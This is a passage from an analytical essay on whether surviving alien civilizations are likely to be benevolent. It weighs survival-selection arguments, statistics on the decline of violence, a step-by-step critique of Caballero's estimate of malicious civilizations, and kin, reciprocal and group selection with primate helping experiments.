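On these assumptions, the optimists are right that long survival is evidence for benevolence. Even in the case with coercion, learning that a civilization has survived raises the probability that it is benevolent toward us from 5 to 11 per cent. But someone who began with a low estimate should still have a low one afterwards.

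### Peace by force and peace by threat

A singleton can prevent self-destruction without making anyone kinder, so Cannon limited his premise to decentralized power. In Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), the science writer Keith Cooper says it is faulty logic to conclude that long-lived aliens must have given up war, though he understands why people think so. A dictatorship like the one in Orwell's *1984* could also keep a planet at peace.

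The force might even become invisible. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow, replying to Brin, imagines an ancient species that allows only conformists to breed. After enough generations, its members would learn the expected behaviour almost automatically and need no police. A visitor might easily mistake this calm, orderly society for a gentle one. Copies of a single artificial mind might never have quarrelled at all, so their survival would be even weaker evidence of benevolence.

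The optimists' best answer is that coercion may not last. Rulers who punish critics do not hear about their own mistakes, and a singleton has no rival government to carry on if it blunders. Barkow notes that his conformists would change slowly and be vulnerable to sudden shifts in their environment. If coerced civilizations survived one time in ten instead of one time in two, the peaceable share in the example would rise back to 67 per cent. That share therefore depends heavily on how durable a planet-wide tyranny would be, and nobody has seen one. A singleton might also be benevolent, but we could not tell it from a cruel one by its survival alone.

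Under deterrence, several powers can destroy each other but hold back because they fear retaliation. None of them needs to wish the others well. Deterrence can easily explain some decades of peace, but it is a weaker explanation for longer periods. If it has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a civilization that relies on it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Optimists can fairly say that a civilization 10,000 years ahead of us must have found something more reliable.

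But a more reliable arrangement need not be a kinder one. Out of self-interest, the rival powers could inspect each other's arsenals, take their weapons off alert and build in long delays before anyone can fire. If they cut the risk to one in a million each year, half of such civilizations would last about 700,000 years. Great age is good evidence that a civilization has a stable peace, whatever its motives for keeping it.

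### When aggression is survivable

The second step assumes that attackers can do more damage than defenders can prevent. Cannon supported this with the history of weapons, and it may be true of Earth so far, but it need not remain true. If a civilization develops shelters, vaccines and interceptors that work against anything its factions can build, those factions can fight for ages without destroying it. The last row of the table shows a mild version of this, in which aggressive civilizations survive a quarter of the time. If they survived as often as peaceable ones, we could infer nothing about a civilization's benevolence from its survival. The survival argument therefore works only if advanced technology is extremely dangerous, and the safer we think it is, the less we can learn from a civilization having survived with it.

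Settling other worlds could have a similar effect. Suppose an aggressive civilization has 14 separate worlds, each with the same 5 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is then 51 per cent, slightly better than the chance assumed for a peaceable civilization with a single world.

This calculation treats the worlds as independent, and they might not be. A civilization that can send settlers to another star can probably send weapons there too. Frank Drake, the astronomer who ran the first modern radio search, lists as one possible reason nobody has colonized the galaxy that civilizations may fear attack by colonies they can't control. If that fear is justified, colonies and their home world could go to war, so aggression stays dangerous even after a civilization spreads. The order of events on Earth also supports the optimists, since humans built nuclear weapons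 well before they could live permanently anywhere else. That is only one case, however, and a frightened home world might deal with the danger by using coercion to keep its colonies under strict control.

Civilizations can also end without war. An article published by NASA (2017) considers the possibility that intelligence brings an instinct for unsustainable expansion and that intelligent beings unintentionally destroy themselves. Such a danger favours civilizations that limit their growth, and it would destroy a kind but careless civilization as readily as a cruel one.

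### Peace at home, hostility abroad

A species at peace with itself might still mistreat outsiders, as Haldane's remark about captive sea lions suggests. The economist Robin Hanson, who also replied to Brin, thinks the usual mistake is to treat aggression as a single quantity that a society has more or less of. In his view, advanced societies learn to fit their behaviour more closely to circumstances, so people start fewer pointless fights but more readily exploit anyone who cannot fight back. His example is academics who are cordial to their equals but unfair when they review the work of rivals who cannot retaliate.

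Barkow describes how a species could inherit hostility to outsiders. If two intelligent species evolved on one planet and preyed on each other until only one remained, the winners might automatically hate any other intelligent species and regard peace with aliens as insane. Their equivalent of SETI could be a search for enemies. Cooper imagines the opposite case, a harsh world where different species had to work together to survive. Such beings might find it natural to help a stranger. We have no way to tell which history is more common.

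The survival argument also gives no grounds for choosing between them. A civilization destroys itself when its members attack others who can hit back, or when they wreck something they all depend on. Mistreating a harmless species on a distant planet carries neither risk. This is why, in the example, the fraction of peaceable civilizations that care about outsiders is a quarter both before and after the danger. Survival could raise that fraction only if concern for strangers also helped a civilization keep the peace at home.

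Optimists have some reason to think that long survival selects for benevolence. Harrison found that societies have come to treat more people as insiders, which suggests that people who learn to respect one unfamiliar group may find it easier to respect the next. If old civilizations kept peace by learning this kind of respect, many of them might extend it to us. But they would not have had that practice if they kept peace through treaties and inspections.

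### Kent on competition among the survivors

A civilization that avoids destroying itself with its own weapons may still be destroyed by its neighbours. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent assumes that inhabited planets are valuable, far apart and very hard to find unless their inhabitants give themselves away. If even some civilizations prey on those they notice, conspicuous species will tend to disappear and inconspicuous ones will remain. This can happen without anyone planning it, since some species may hide out of prudence while others may survive because they were never curious enough to call out.

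Kent considers the objection that any species able to cross interstellar space would have learned to respect other cultures. He would like to believe it, but thinks the last few thousand years on Earth give little encouragement. Everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources, so he expects any species that controls a lot of them to have kept a strong urge to live and multiply. He also describes how a quiet species, worried that a noisy neighbour will attract predators to the area, may decide that destroying the neighbour is safer than leaving it alone. A species could do this out of fear, without greed, even if it had never fought a war at home.

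Competition of this kind would do the most harm to the civilizations the optimists hope to find. Suppose that all the survivors who care about outsiders try to contact them, and that predators destroy half of these survivors. Then 1.25 of the remaining 21.75 civilizations, or about 6 per cent, are benevolent toward outsiders. This is hardly more than the 5 per cent in the example before any civilization had destroyed itself.

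Kent finds a serious problem in his own proposal. A predator that takes over a conspicuous planet may reveal itself, because distant observers can see that the planet has gone quiet and guess why. Those observers might then attack the predator, and others might attack them. If this risk deters every potential attacker, the conspicuous species can keep broadcasting safely. Kent therefore settles for a mix of strategies, in which some species hunt, some wait to see who hunts, and others stay hidden. He admits that this competition might not suppress conspicuous life at all.

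Optimists can add that the danger Kent describes is probably rarer than the one Sagan describes, because every advanced civilization has to live with its own weapons but only some ever meet a neighbour. Sagan calculated that even with a million civilizations in the galaxy, the nearest would typically be about 300 light-years away.

They can also question the urge to multiply. In *Galactic Civilizations*, Newman and Sagan (1978) studied how population growth would affect the spread of civilizations between stars. Brin, in *Xenology*, reports their suggestion that truly advanced cultures would keep their populations steady, though he counts it among the excuses that people make for extraterrestrials. The suggestion is reasonable for a civilization that stays on a few worlds, since it would otherwise run out of room. It is less convincing for the galaxy as a whole, where a single civilization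 that kept growing could end up with more worlds than all the restrained ones. A civilization with a steady population could also still fear noisy neighbours.

Another reply to Kent is that such advanced beings would have no use for anything we own. Kent answers that conquest may take them almost no effort. He imagines three bored undergraduates from Sirius rearranging Earth's ecosystem as a holiday project, using borrowed laboratory equipment. Sagan had also pictured small groups, but his were amateur radio operators sending helpful messages to younger worlds. When a few individuals have that much power, their civilization's average character matters less to us than whether anyone restrains its worst members.

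### Brin on which societies last

Harrison's evidence comes mostly from the last two centuries, but Brin's main doubt comes from the thousands of years before them. He argues that once people had farming and metal, nearly all their societies became pyramids in which a small class of nobles and priests ruled everyone else. Metal weapons let a small armed group dominate many unarmed people, and the rulers then suppressed any competition that might have displaced them or their children. Brin calls this feudal order an "attractor state", a condition that a system tends to fall into and stay in. He greatly prefers the open societies of the last two centuries, where a large and confident middle class outnumbers the poor and does not fear the rich. But he considers them unstable, because in every generation some people try to turn them back into pyramids. He asks how often such societies would arise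 elsewhere if the descendants of sociable apes can barely keep one going.

Harrison and Brin could both be right about the history, because societies have moved in both directions. Over long periods, the share of civilizations that are open depends on how often each change happens. Suppose that an open civilization has a 1 per cent chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny. After 10,000 years, 37 per cent of open civilizations would still be open, and after 100,000 years almost none would be. But if tyrannies instead had a 3 per cent chance per century of opening up, the share of open civilizations would settle at about three quarters. Harrison's observation that authoritarian governments have given way to democracies is evidence that tyrannies open up at a high rate. But all the governments he cites had neighbours, so people living under a tyranny could flee abroad, compare their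 lives with those of foreigners or see their rulers lose a war. They could do none of these things under a planet-wide singleton, so tyranny might last much longer there.

Optimists can draw a good reply from Brin's own account. He thinks feudal rulers would fear change so much that they would never allow spaceflight or even messages to the stars. Feudal civilizations would then stay home and silent, so the ones we met would mostly be open. This reply works for species that became feudal early, but less well for a civilization that reached the stars while it was open and lost its freedom later, because the new rulers would inherit the ships and transmitters.

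According to Brin, open societies succeed because courts, markets and elections make ambitious people compete under rules, not because everyone has goodwill. Without such rules, the strong would unite against the weak. But the rules protect people who can vote, sue and trade, which a newly discovered species on another planet could not do.

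## What human history can tell us about other species

Harrison and Brin drew opposite lessons from human history, but both treated this single case as a guide to civilizations in general. According to probability theory, how far one case should change a person's opinion depends heavily on the opinion they started with.

### One case and two priors

Suppose that an unknown share of technological species is benevolent, and that before observing any of them we consider every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely (a uniform prior). We then observe humanity and count it as benevolent. This observation is nine times as likely if the share is 90 per cent as if it is 10 per cent, so high shares become more probable and low ones less. Our average estimate rises from 50 to about 67 per cent, but the range with a 95 per cent chance of containing the true share runs from about 16 to 99 per cent.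 From one case we can conclude that benevolent species are unlikely to be very rare, but we can conclude little more about how common they are.

The calculation is easy to repeat for someone with another prior. Statisticians often use a family of priors called beta distributions. A person with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior reasons roughly as if she had already seen *a* species that were benevolent and *b* that were not. If she then observes *n* species, of which *s* are benevolent, her estimate of the share becomes

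(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), observing one benevolent species gives an estimate of (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 2/3, for the share of species that are benevolent. A sceptic who expects about one species in ten to be benevolent might start from Beta(1, 9). The same observation would then give 2/11, or about 18 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from 3 to 45 per cent.

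These two people have seen the same species and accept the same verdict on it, yet one estimate is almost four times the other. Their estimates would be much closer if they could examine more species. If 60 out of 100 turned out to be benevolent, they would estimate 60 and 55 per cent. With only one case, their estimates depend mostly on their priors. They cannot settle the matter by agreeing on the uniform prior, because even odds need a reason as much as the sceptic's 10 per cent does.

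### Whether we are a fair sample

The calculation also assumes that humanity is a random draw from all technological species. Astronomers face the same problem when they ask whether other civilizations exist. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) starts from the idea that our own existence was probably not a wild fluke, so we should expect at least about one communicating civilization in the observable universe. If the expected number is exactly one, the chance that another exists, given that ours does, is 42 per cent. The same formula gives 0.5 per cent if the expected number is 0.01.

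One defense of the lower number is that we would find ourselves on an inhabited planet no matter how rare such planets were. Nautilus' *Life on Earth Is a Sketchy Guide to an Alien Civilization* calls this selection effect "winner bias" and uses it to criticize estimates that assume intelligent life elsewhere takes about five billion years to appear, as it seems to have done here.

Winner bias could affect estimates of benevolence too. Perhaps only a species with some notion of caring about others would wonder how common such care is. Any species that asks the question would then find at least some benevolence in itself, whether 1 per cent of species are benevolent or 90 per cent. Since the observation would be equally probable either way, the estimate should stay at the prior. This argument is probably too strong, because a ruthless species might also want to know whether its neighbours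 are benevolent. But to the extent that the argument holds, the estimate should move from two thirds back toward one half.

### Whether humans count as a benevolent case

Many people would also refuse to count humanity as benevolent, since benevolence has to extend to those who can give nothing in return. People give blood anonymously and send money to victims of distant earthquakes, but they also raise billions of animals for slaughter, and our treatment of other species is the nearest thing we have to a record of how we treat outsiders with no power over us. Inference's *Planetary Intelligence* argues that people currently look after the biosphere only to the extent that it benefits them. "Only" is too strong, because many people pay to protect animals they will never see. Humans might also be kinder than other mammals, but that would not by itself make us benevolent, because the definition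 sets a fixed standard.

The verdict on humanity changes the estimates as follows:

| Prior | Estimate before looking | Humans count as benevolent | Humans count as not benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Someone who finds the human record evenly mixed could count it as half a success and half a failure. With a uniform prior, her estimate would then be 1.5/3, or one half, the same as before she counted it.

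### Whether violence has declined

Optimists can reply that the direction of change matters more than the present record. If people have been growing kinder for centuries, older species may have gone further in the same direction. Harrison relied partly on this trend. The best-known proponent of the idea that such a trend exists is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence of almost every kind has declined over the long run. He usually measures violence relative to population, so the decline is in each person's chance of being killed by someone else.

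The part of this claim about war has met serious statistical objections. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 armed conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Most were fairly small, but a few were so large that the average number of casualties depends mainly on them. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties began about 93 years apart on average, and a typical gap differed from that average by more than a century. When they wrote, the world had gone roughly sixty years without such a war, which would be unsurprising even if the danger had not changed.

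Cirillo and Taleb also object to the way Pinker adjusts for population. Historians have attributed about 13 million deaths to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. Scaled to the world population of 2015, that becomes about 390 million, while the 73 million victims of the Second World War become about 230 million. This makes the rebellion look much worse than the war. But the 13 million comes from tax records, and Cirillo and Taleb think it could be ten times too high, because the drop in recorded taxpayers may reflect a shortage of tax collectors rather than deaths.

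Adjusting for population still makes some sense. If the world has ten times as many people and the same number of killings, the average person is less murderous, which is closer to what we want to know about a species. But Clauset (2019) points out in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that researchers have little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. The world's population has risen so fast in the last two centuries that dividing by it will nearly always produce a decline, even if wars are as frequent and kill as many people as ever.

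Clauset, a computer scientist, studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began once every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the drop, he generated artificial histories in which the risk never changes, keeping the dates of the real wars and drawing each war's size at random from the historical record. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one since 1940. He estimated that the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years to count as good evidence of a lasting change. If there had been no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

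These results don't prove that the danger has stayed the same. Clauset allows that it may have fallen, though not dramatically, and any test based on so few large wars will miss modest changes. He cites research suggesting that alliances, trade and democracy make war less likely. But he also notes that peace among European powers may have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total almost unchanged. Cirillo and Taleb write that their data neither support nor refute a structural change. Cirillo went further in *Forecasting* (2020), writing that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb writes that the average future conflict should be about three times as deadly as the average past one, because the historical record is too short to contain the worst wars that could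 happen and past averages are therefore too low.

Pinker's case that violence has declined is stronger for homicide than for war, because homicides are common enough to show a clear trend. This supports the claim that people in many places have become less violent toward those they live among. Whether they have also become more benevolent depends on why the violence declined.

### Larger groups and distant peoples

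In *Aliens*, Peter Turchin, who studies how societies evolve, argues that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years. He thinks the main reason is that people learned to cooperate in larger and larger groups, which suppressed violence among their own members. Wars between these groups grew bigger, but a smaller fraction of people died in them. This explanation does not require people to have become kinder.

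The number of violent deaths can rise while the rate falls. In an invented example, a valley of 1,000 people loses 10 a year to feuds, which is 1 per cent. Centuries later the valley belongs to a kingdom of a million people, where the king hangs murderers and 1,000 people a year die in wars with other kingdoms. A hundred times as many people now die by violence, but the rate has fallen to 0.1 per cent. The king's subjects may be no kinder than the villagers were, since the threat of hanging could be what stops them from feuding.

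War may even have helped create the larger groups. Turchin, Thomas Currie and others found that large societies in Africa, Europe and Asia arose more often where farming had a longer history and where warfare was more intense. The researchers measured the intensity of warfare only indirectly, by distance from the Eurasian steppe, where mounted raiders came from. But if they are right, people learned to live in peace with millions of fellow subjects partly because they had dangerous enemies.

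Turchin adds that wars between culturally distant peoples are much more likely to end in atrocity and genocide than wars between similar ones. Most people are reluctant to kill other humans, and find it easier once they have persuaded themselves that their victims are less than human. Extraterrestrials who evolved under similar pressures would not need to persuade themselves, because we really would be another species. Even a steady fall in the kingdom's murder rate may not show how its people would treat strangers overseas.

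The pattern has exceptions. In Britain, many thousands of people campaigned to abolish the slave trade on behalf of Africans they would never meet, and most of the campaigners gained nothing by it. Optimists need evidence like this because it shows people caring about culturally distant strangers who had little to offer in return. But the campaign was fairly recent, and it opposed a trade that the campaigners' own country had carried on for generations.

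Concern for all life would not necessarily protect us either. Turchin imagines visitors who hold life sacred but set about replacing our customs because they find them repugnant. He also imagines visitors so appalled at how badly we run the planet that they cut the human population to 500 million.

### Denning and the lessons of colonial contact

Turchin and Hawking both use the European conquest of the Americas as their model of contact with a stronger civilization. Wright and Oman-Reagan, drawing on the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, object that such analogies, hopeful or grim, rest on partial versions of history. They also cite her on the habit of projecting human values onto extraterrestrials when almost no data exist.

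Wright and Oman-Reagan give examples of what popular versions of history leave out. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart wrote that advanced aliens would have colonized the Galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". His "we" leaves out the people who were colonized. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke held up the passengers of the *Mayflower* as a model for settlers in space because so many of them were "eggheads". More than half of the passengers died within six months, and the colonists learned from the Wampanoag, who already lived there, how to farm and hunt the local foods.

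Stephen Hawking drew a grim conclusion about alien contact from Columbus's arrival in the Americas. A historian could draw a more hopeful one from the Wampanoag, who helped weak and hungry colonists, though they may have wanted an ally in return. Both episodes are part of human history, but neither shows how often contact goes well or badly.

The conquest of the Americas is also weaker evidence about character than it first appears. Turchin notes that Eurasian germs devastated the American populations, and germs kill whether or not their carriers mean harm. The deaths from disease are a good reason to fear contact with a species whose diseases could infect us, but they are not evidence about that species' intentions. The enslavement and massacres do show what the conquerors were willing to do.

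A related mistake is to rank societies on a single ladder from primitive and violent to advanced and enlightened. Wright and Oman-Reagan trace this idea to nineteenth-century theories that put European culture at the top. Social scientists have abandoned those theories, but people still apply them to aliens. The film *Mars Attacks!* mocks this with a scientist who assures the American president that the Martians must be peaceful, since an advanced civilization is by definition not barbaric.

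Despite Denning's criticism, historical cases are good evidence of what a species like ours can do. The conquest shows that people who teach kindness toward their neighbours can destroy weaker strangers, and the abolition campaign shows that people can also make some sacrifices for strangers. To say what an unknown species will probably do, we would need to know how often such things happen across many species.

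### Caballero's estimate, step by step

In *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022), Alberto Caballero tried to calculate that prevalence from human history alone. Caballero, then a doctoral student in conflict resolution at the University of Vigo in Spain, asked how likely humans would be to invade an inhabited planet once they could reach one, and applied the answer to the whole galaxy.

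According to Live Science's *4 hostile alien civilizations may lurk in the Milky Way*, Alberto Caballero began by counting invasions between 1915 and 2022. He found that 51 of the world's 195 countries had launched at least one, with the United States launching the most, at 14. He weighted each country's figure by its share of world military spending, which was 38 per cent for the United States, then added up the results and divided by 195. This gave him a current probability of 0.028 per cent that humans would invade an extraterrestrial civilization. The country figures in his preprint actually add up to 5.14 per cent, which gives 0.026 per cent when divided by 195, but the error makes little difference.

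The figure he entered for each country is a far more serious problem. It is the country's share of all the invasions, not its chance of invading. The United States launched 14 out of 158, or 8.9 per cent. If every country had invaded ten times as often, that share would be the same, and so would the final answer of 0.028 per cent. If the United States had launched the only invasion, its share would be 100 per cent. Multiplying that by 38 per cent and dividing by 195 gives 0.19 per cent, so by this method a century with one invasion is about seven times as dangerous as a century with 158.

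A more natural reading of the same data would be that 51 of 195 countries, or 26 per cent, invaded another country within about a century. That is more than 900 times Caballero's figure, but it would be no better as a forecast about aliens, because a country sending troops over a border is not much like a species sending a fleet to another star. Since the question is about species, one could also treat humanity as a single case, and then it is almost certain that one part of it will invade another within a century. The data do not determine which of these numbers to use.

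Caballero next assumed that a Type-1 civilization on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by energy use, could travel to nearby stars. From the growth in energy consumption, he calculated that humanity would reach this level in 259.5 years. He also found that invasions had declined by an average of 1.15 per cent a year over the last 50 years. If they keep declining at that rate, the 0.028 per cent figure will fall to 0.0014 per cent by the time we can reach the stars.

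His arithmetic is correct, but he extends a 50-year trend over a period five times as long, and Clauset found that kind of trend hard to distinguish from chance. In Clauset's model, which assumes a constant risk, each century has a 43 per cent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. Over 259.5 years, the chance of at least one such war would be about 77 per cent.

Caballero then multiplied 0.0014 per cent by 15,785, the Italian SETI scientist Claudio Maccone's estimate of the number of civilizations in the galaxy, and got 0.22 malicious civilizations. The percentage was supposed to be the chance that a civilization like ours would invade another planet, but here he treats it as the share of civilizations that are malicious. If every driver in a town has a 1 per cent chance of causing a crash, it doesn't follow that 1 per cent of them crash on purpose.

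The result depends almost entirely on the trend in invasions. With no decline, the same multiplication gives 4.42, the source of the four civilizations in the headlines. If invasions instead increased by 1.15 per cent a year, it would give about 86. Caballero told Vice, in *There Are 4 ‘Malicious Extraterrestrial Civilizations’ in Milky Way, Researcher Estimates*, that he had left 4.42 out of the paper partly because civilizations at our level could not reach us anyway. His other reason, that we do not know whether the others are like us, applies equally to 0.22.

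Finally, he estimates the danger of sending one message to one planet. On his own assumptions, dividing 0.22 malicious civilizations among 40 billion planets gives a 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per cent chance that the planet is home to one. The preprint gives 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ per cent, which overstates the danger a hundredfold, as though he had converted a fraction into a percentage twice.

He concludes that the danger is about a hundred times lower than the probability that a planet-killing asteroid will strike the Earth. Such an impact happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any one year is 10⁻⁶ per cent. His conclusion doesn't match either figure for a message, since the printed one is only 18 times lower than the chance of an impact and the corrected one is about 1,800 times lower.

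| Step | Caballero's figure | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 195 countries | 0.028% | 0.026% |
| After 259.5 years of decline, starting from 0.028% | 0.0014% | 0.0014% |
| Malicious civilizations among 15,785 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Danger of one message | 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ % | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ % |
| How far below the yearly asteroid risk | about 100 times | 18 times as printed, 1,800 times as corrected |

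The comparison would fail even with the right numbers, because the asteroid figure is a chance per year and the other is a chance per message. Whether messages are safer than asteroids depends on how many we send and how many planets each one reaches. The best-known message, sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974, went toward a cluster of about 300,000 stars. If each star had one planet of the kind Caballero counts, the corrected risk from that message would be about 170 times the yearly asteroid risk.

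Less than three months after the preprint appeared, Emory Taylor replied in *Malicious aliens and why Caballero's estimates about them should be rejected* (2022). Taylor objects that the method uses questionable hypotheses and leaves out important parameters, and concludes that both the method and the estimates should be rejected. The first step alone justifies rejecting both, since no later calculation can turn a share of invasions into a probability of invading. Caballero says he used upper limits to be cautious, but they don't make the estimates cautious because they are limits on the wrong quantity.

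In the abstract of a new version, published in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, Caballero (2025) still puts the danger two orders of magnitude below that of an asteroid impact, and still gives no time period for the comparison. He now also estimates the IQ of an advanced civilization, applies the correlation between intelligence and aggression in humans, and finds a negligible probability that the civilization would attack. But a correlation among humans holds at best within the human range, and it may have causes, such as schooling or poverty, that have no counterpart in another species.

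The calculation also rests on the monocultural fallacy, because it gives each civilization a single probability of attacking. The survey *SETI in 2022* (Wright, Huston and colleagues, 2024) mentions both Caballero's estimate and Taylor's rebuttal. It also describes a paper by Lindsey, who points out that political scientists had already criticized treating a state as one rational actor. Caballero's own data show that behavior varies within a civilization, since 144 of the 195 countries launched no invasion.

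Caballero acknowledged the estimate's basic weakness. "We don't know the mind of extraterrestrials", he told Vice, and said they might lack our empathy or be more prone to psychopathic behaviour. He hoped that putting a number on the danger would start a debate about whether to send messages. His estimate cannot help much in that debate, because everything in it about character comes from one species, our own.

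### Our descendants and other species

Human history is better evidence about our own descendants than about other species. A doctor who has measured a child every year can make a decent guess at that child's adult height, but the same measurements are much less useful for predicting the height of a child she has never met, and useless for a foal. Our descendants would start with our laws, courts and habits, and whatever has made people less violent would keep working until something interfered. If Pinker is right that violence has declined, the trend is a reason for moderate hope about the next few generations.

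The hope weakens the further ahead we look, since one great war could undo the trend and later generations may be able to redesign their own temperament. These possibilities widen the range of outcomes we should forecast, but the human record is still relevant because those generations would start from it.

A species that evolved elsewhere would not share our history, and it could be a billion years ahead of us. Preposterous Universe's *If Aliens Decided to Destroy Humanity, Could We Blame Them?* compares that gap to the one between us and red algae. Caballero extended a 50-year trend by a factor of about five. To draw conclusions about a species a billion years ahead, we would have to extend a 5,000-year trend by a factor of about 200,000 and assume that the other species had followed the same trend.

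We could avoid that assumption if we knew what caused the human trend and had reason to think the same cause operates elsewhere. Turchin's explanation is the most promising. Wherever groups compete, large groups whose members do not kill one another should tend to beat small groups that feud, and this could be true of creatures with nothing else in common with us. But it would lead us to expect peace within groups, not concern for outsiders. We would be better off if another species shared the abolitionists' sympathy for strangers, but that sympathy may have depended on human emotions, a few religious traditions and the politics of one period. We have no evidence that any of these has an equivalent on another planet.

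## What evolution and other animals suggest

Natural selection is the best candidate for a cause of kindness that could also operate on other planets. It requires only that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Biologists know of no other process that could, without a designer, produce anything as complicated as an animal. If an alien species evolved, selection very probably shaped how its members treat one another.

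Human history shows that one species developed some concern for strangers, but it does not show which of our many peculiarities mattered. With a theory of how altruism evolves, we can state the conditions altruism requires and ask whether another planet would meet them. We can also test the theory on the many species on Earth.

Biologists call an act altruistic if it reduces the actor's own number of surviving offspring and increases someone else's, whatever the actor's motive. Altruism in this sense is only indirect evidence of benevolence, though the two can go together, since an animal that cares about its young for their own sake will usually look after them well.

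### Helping relatives

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours an act that costs the actor offspring. His rule is

rb > c

Here *c* is the number of offspring the actor loses and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is to share the actor's gene variants than a random member of the population is. It is usually 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 0 for unrelated individuals.

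Suppose a bird can give up one chick to help another bird raise three more. If the other bird is its sister, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than the one chick lost, so the tendency to help will spread. If the other bird is a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375 and the tendency will die out. A cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks for the tendency to spread, and no number would be enough if the birds were unrelated.

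The rule does not depend on DNA. It requires some form of heredity, and help must reach relatives more often than chance, either because animals recognize their kin or because families stay close together. On another planet, the values of *r* could be very different from ours. In a species that reproduced by cloning, *r* would be 1 within each clone, and selection would favour any sacrifice that gained the animal's clone-mates more offspring than the animal itself lost. Barkow, in his reply to Brin, imagines a species near the other extreme, whose young hatch independently, like frogs, and whose adults have no concept of parenthood. Kin selection would have little effect there unless hatchlings happened to stay near their siblings. In either species, the altruism would be for relatives, which would not include us.

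### Helping partners and fellow members

Unrelated animals can profit from helping each other if they take turns. The American biologist Robert Trivers described this process, reciprocal altruism, in 1971. In the simplest model, two animals who have just met will meet again with probability *w*, and each helps as long as the other did so last time. Helping then does better than cheating if

wb > c

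If a favour lowers the helper's fitness by one unit and raises the recipient's by three, reciprocal helping can evolve only when the chance of another meeting is greater than one in three. The animals also need to remember who cheated.

Social species on other planets could easily meet these conditions among themselves, but hardly with us. If the nearest civilization is about 300 light-years away, as Sagan estimated, a favour sent by radio could not be returned in less than 600 years. Reputation can extend reciprocity to those who can't repay, but only where an onlooker may reward the helper later, so here too the helper expects something in return.

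Group selection can favour sacrifice for people who are neither close relatives nor regular partners. In an invented example, one group of 100 has 80 altruists and another group of 100 has 20. Everyone benefits from living among altruists, so a selfish member leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the share of altruists in the group. An altruist leaves 0.2 fewer because of the sacrifice.

| | Altruists before | Altruists after one generation |
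|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 192 of 244 (79%) |
| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 of 136 (18%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 216 of 380 (57%) |

Altruists' share of each group falls, but their share of the whole population rises because groups with more altruists grow faster. This gain lasts only if new groups keep forming and keep differing from one another. Otherwise, selfish members eventually take over every group. Many biologists regard this as another description of kin selection, since altruists benefit only when they live among other altruists more often than they would by chance.

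A species elsewhere could meet these conditions if it lived in many small groups and few individuals moved between them. The resulting altruism would be toward members of the same group. If groups grew at one another's expense, the same process could also favour hostility to outsiders. For this reason, Barkow expects a species that evolved through rivalry between groups to be ethnocentric, meaning that its members favour their own group.

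### Which primates help without being asked

Experiments on living animals can test whether altruism appears where these theories predict it. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested 24 groups from 15 primate species. They placed a sliding board outside each group's enclosure, with food at one end and a handle more than two arm's lengths from it. An animal that pulled the handle brought the food within reach of the others but could not get any itself, because the board slid back as soon as it let go.

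Each group had five test sessions of 70 such trials. The researchers counted how often food reached another animal in the last two sessions, after the pullers had had plenty of chances to learn that they would get nothing. They also ran sessions without food, to see whether animals pulled the handle for fun. Where animals kept helping, the researchers put the food out of everyone's reach, because an animal that wants to feed others should gradually stop pulling when nobody can eat.

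The best predictor of unprompted helping was how much care a species' young receive from individuals other than their mothers. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys whose whole families carry and feed the infants, were among the most helpful. In one group of lion tamarins, food reached another animal in 98.6 per cent of the trials in the last regular session. Cooperative hunting, social tolerance and strong bonds predicted helping much less well. Among the nonhuman species, those with larger brains helped slightly less, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for shared childcare. Results from three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich fell close to the line fitted to the other primates.

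So among primates, social structure predicts helping, but intelligence does not. This gives some support to the idea that the human disposition to help has a cause that could recur. But the study covered only 15 species, with just one group tested for most of them, and Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one kind of test. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* describes another problem that critics have raised. Apart from humans, every species in the sample that raises its young cooperatively belongs to one family of monkeys. Those monkeys might all have inherited their helpfulness from one ancestor, which would make them little more than one case. Evidence of unprompted helping in magpies, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, makes cooperative breeding more plausible as a general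 explanation for helping.

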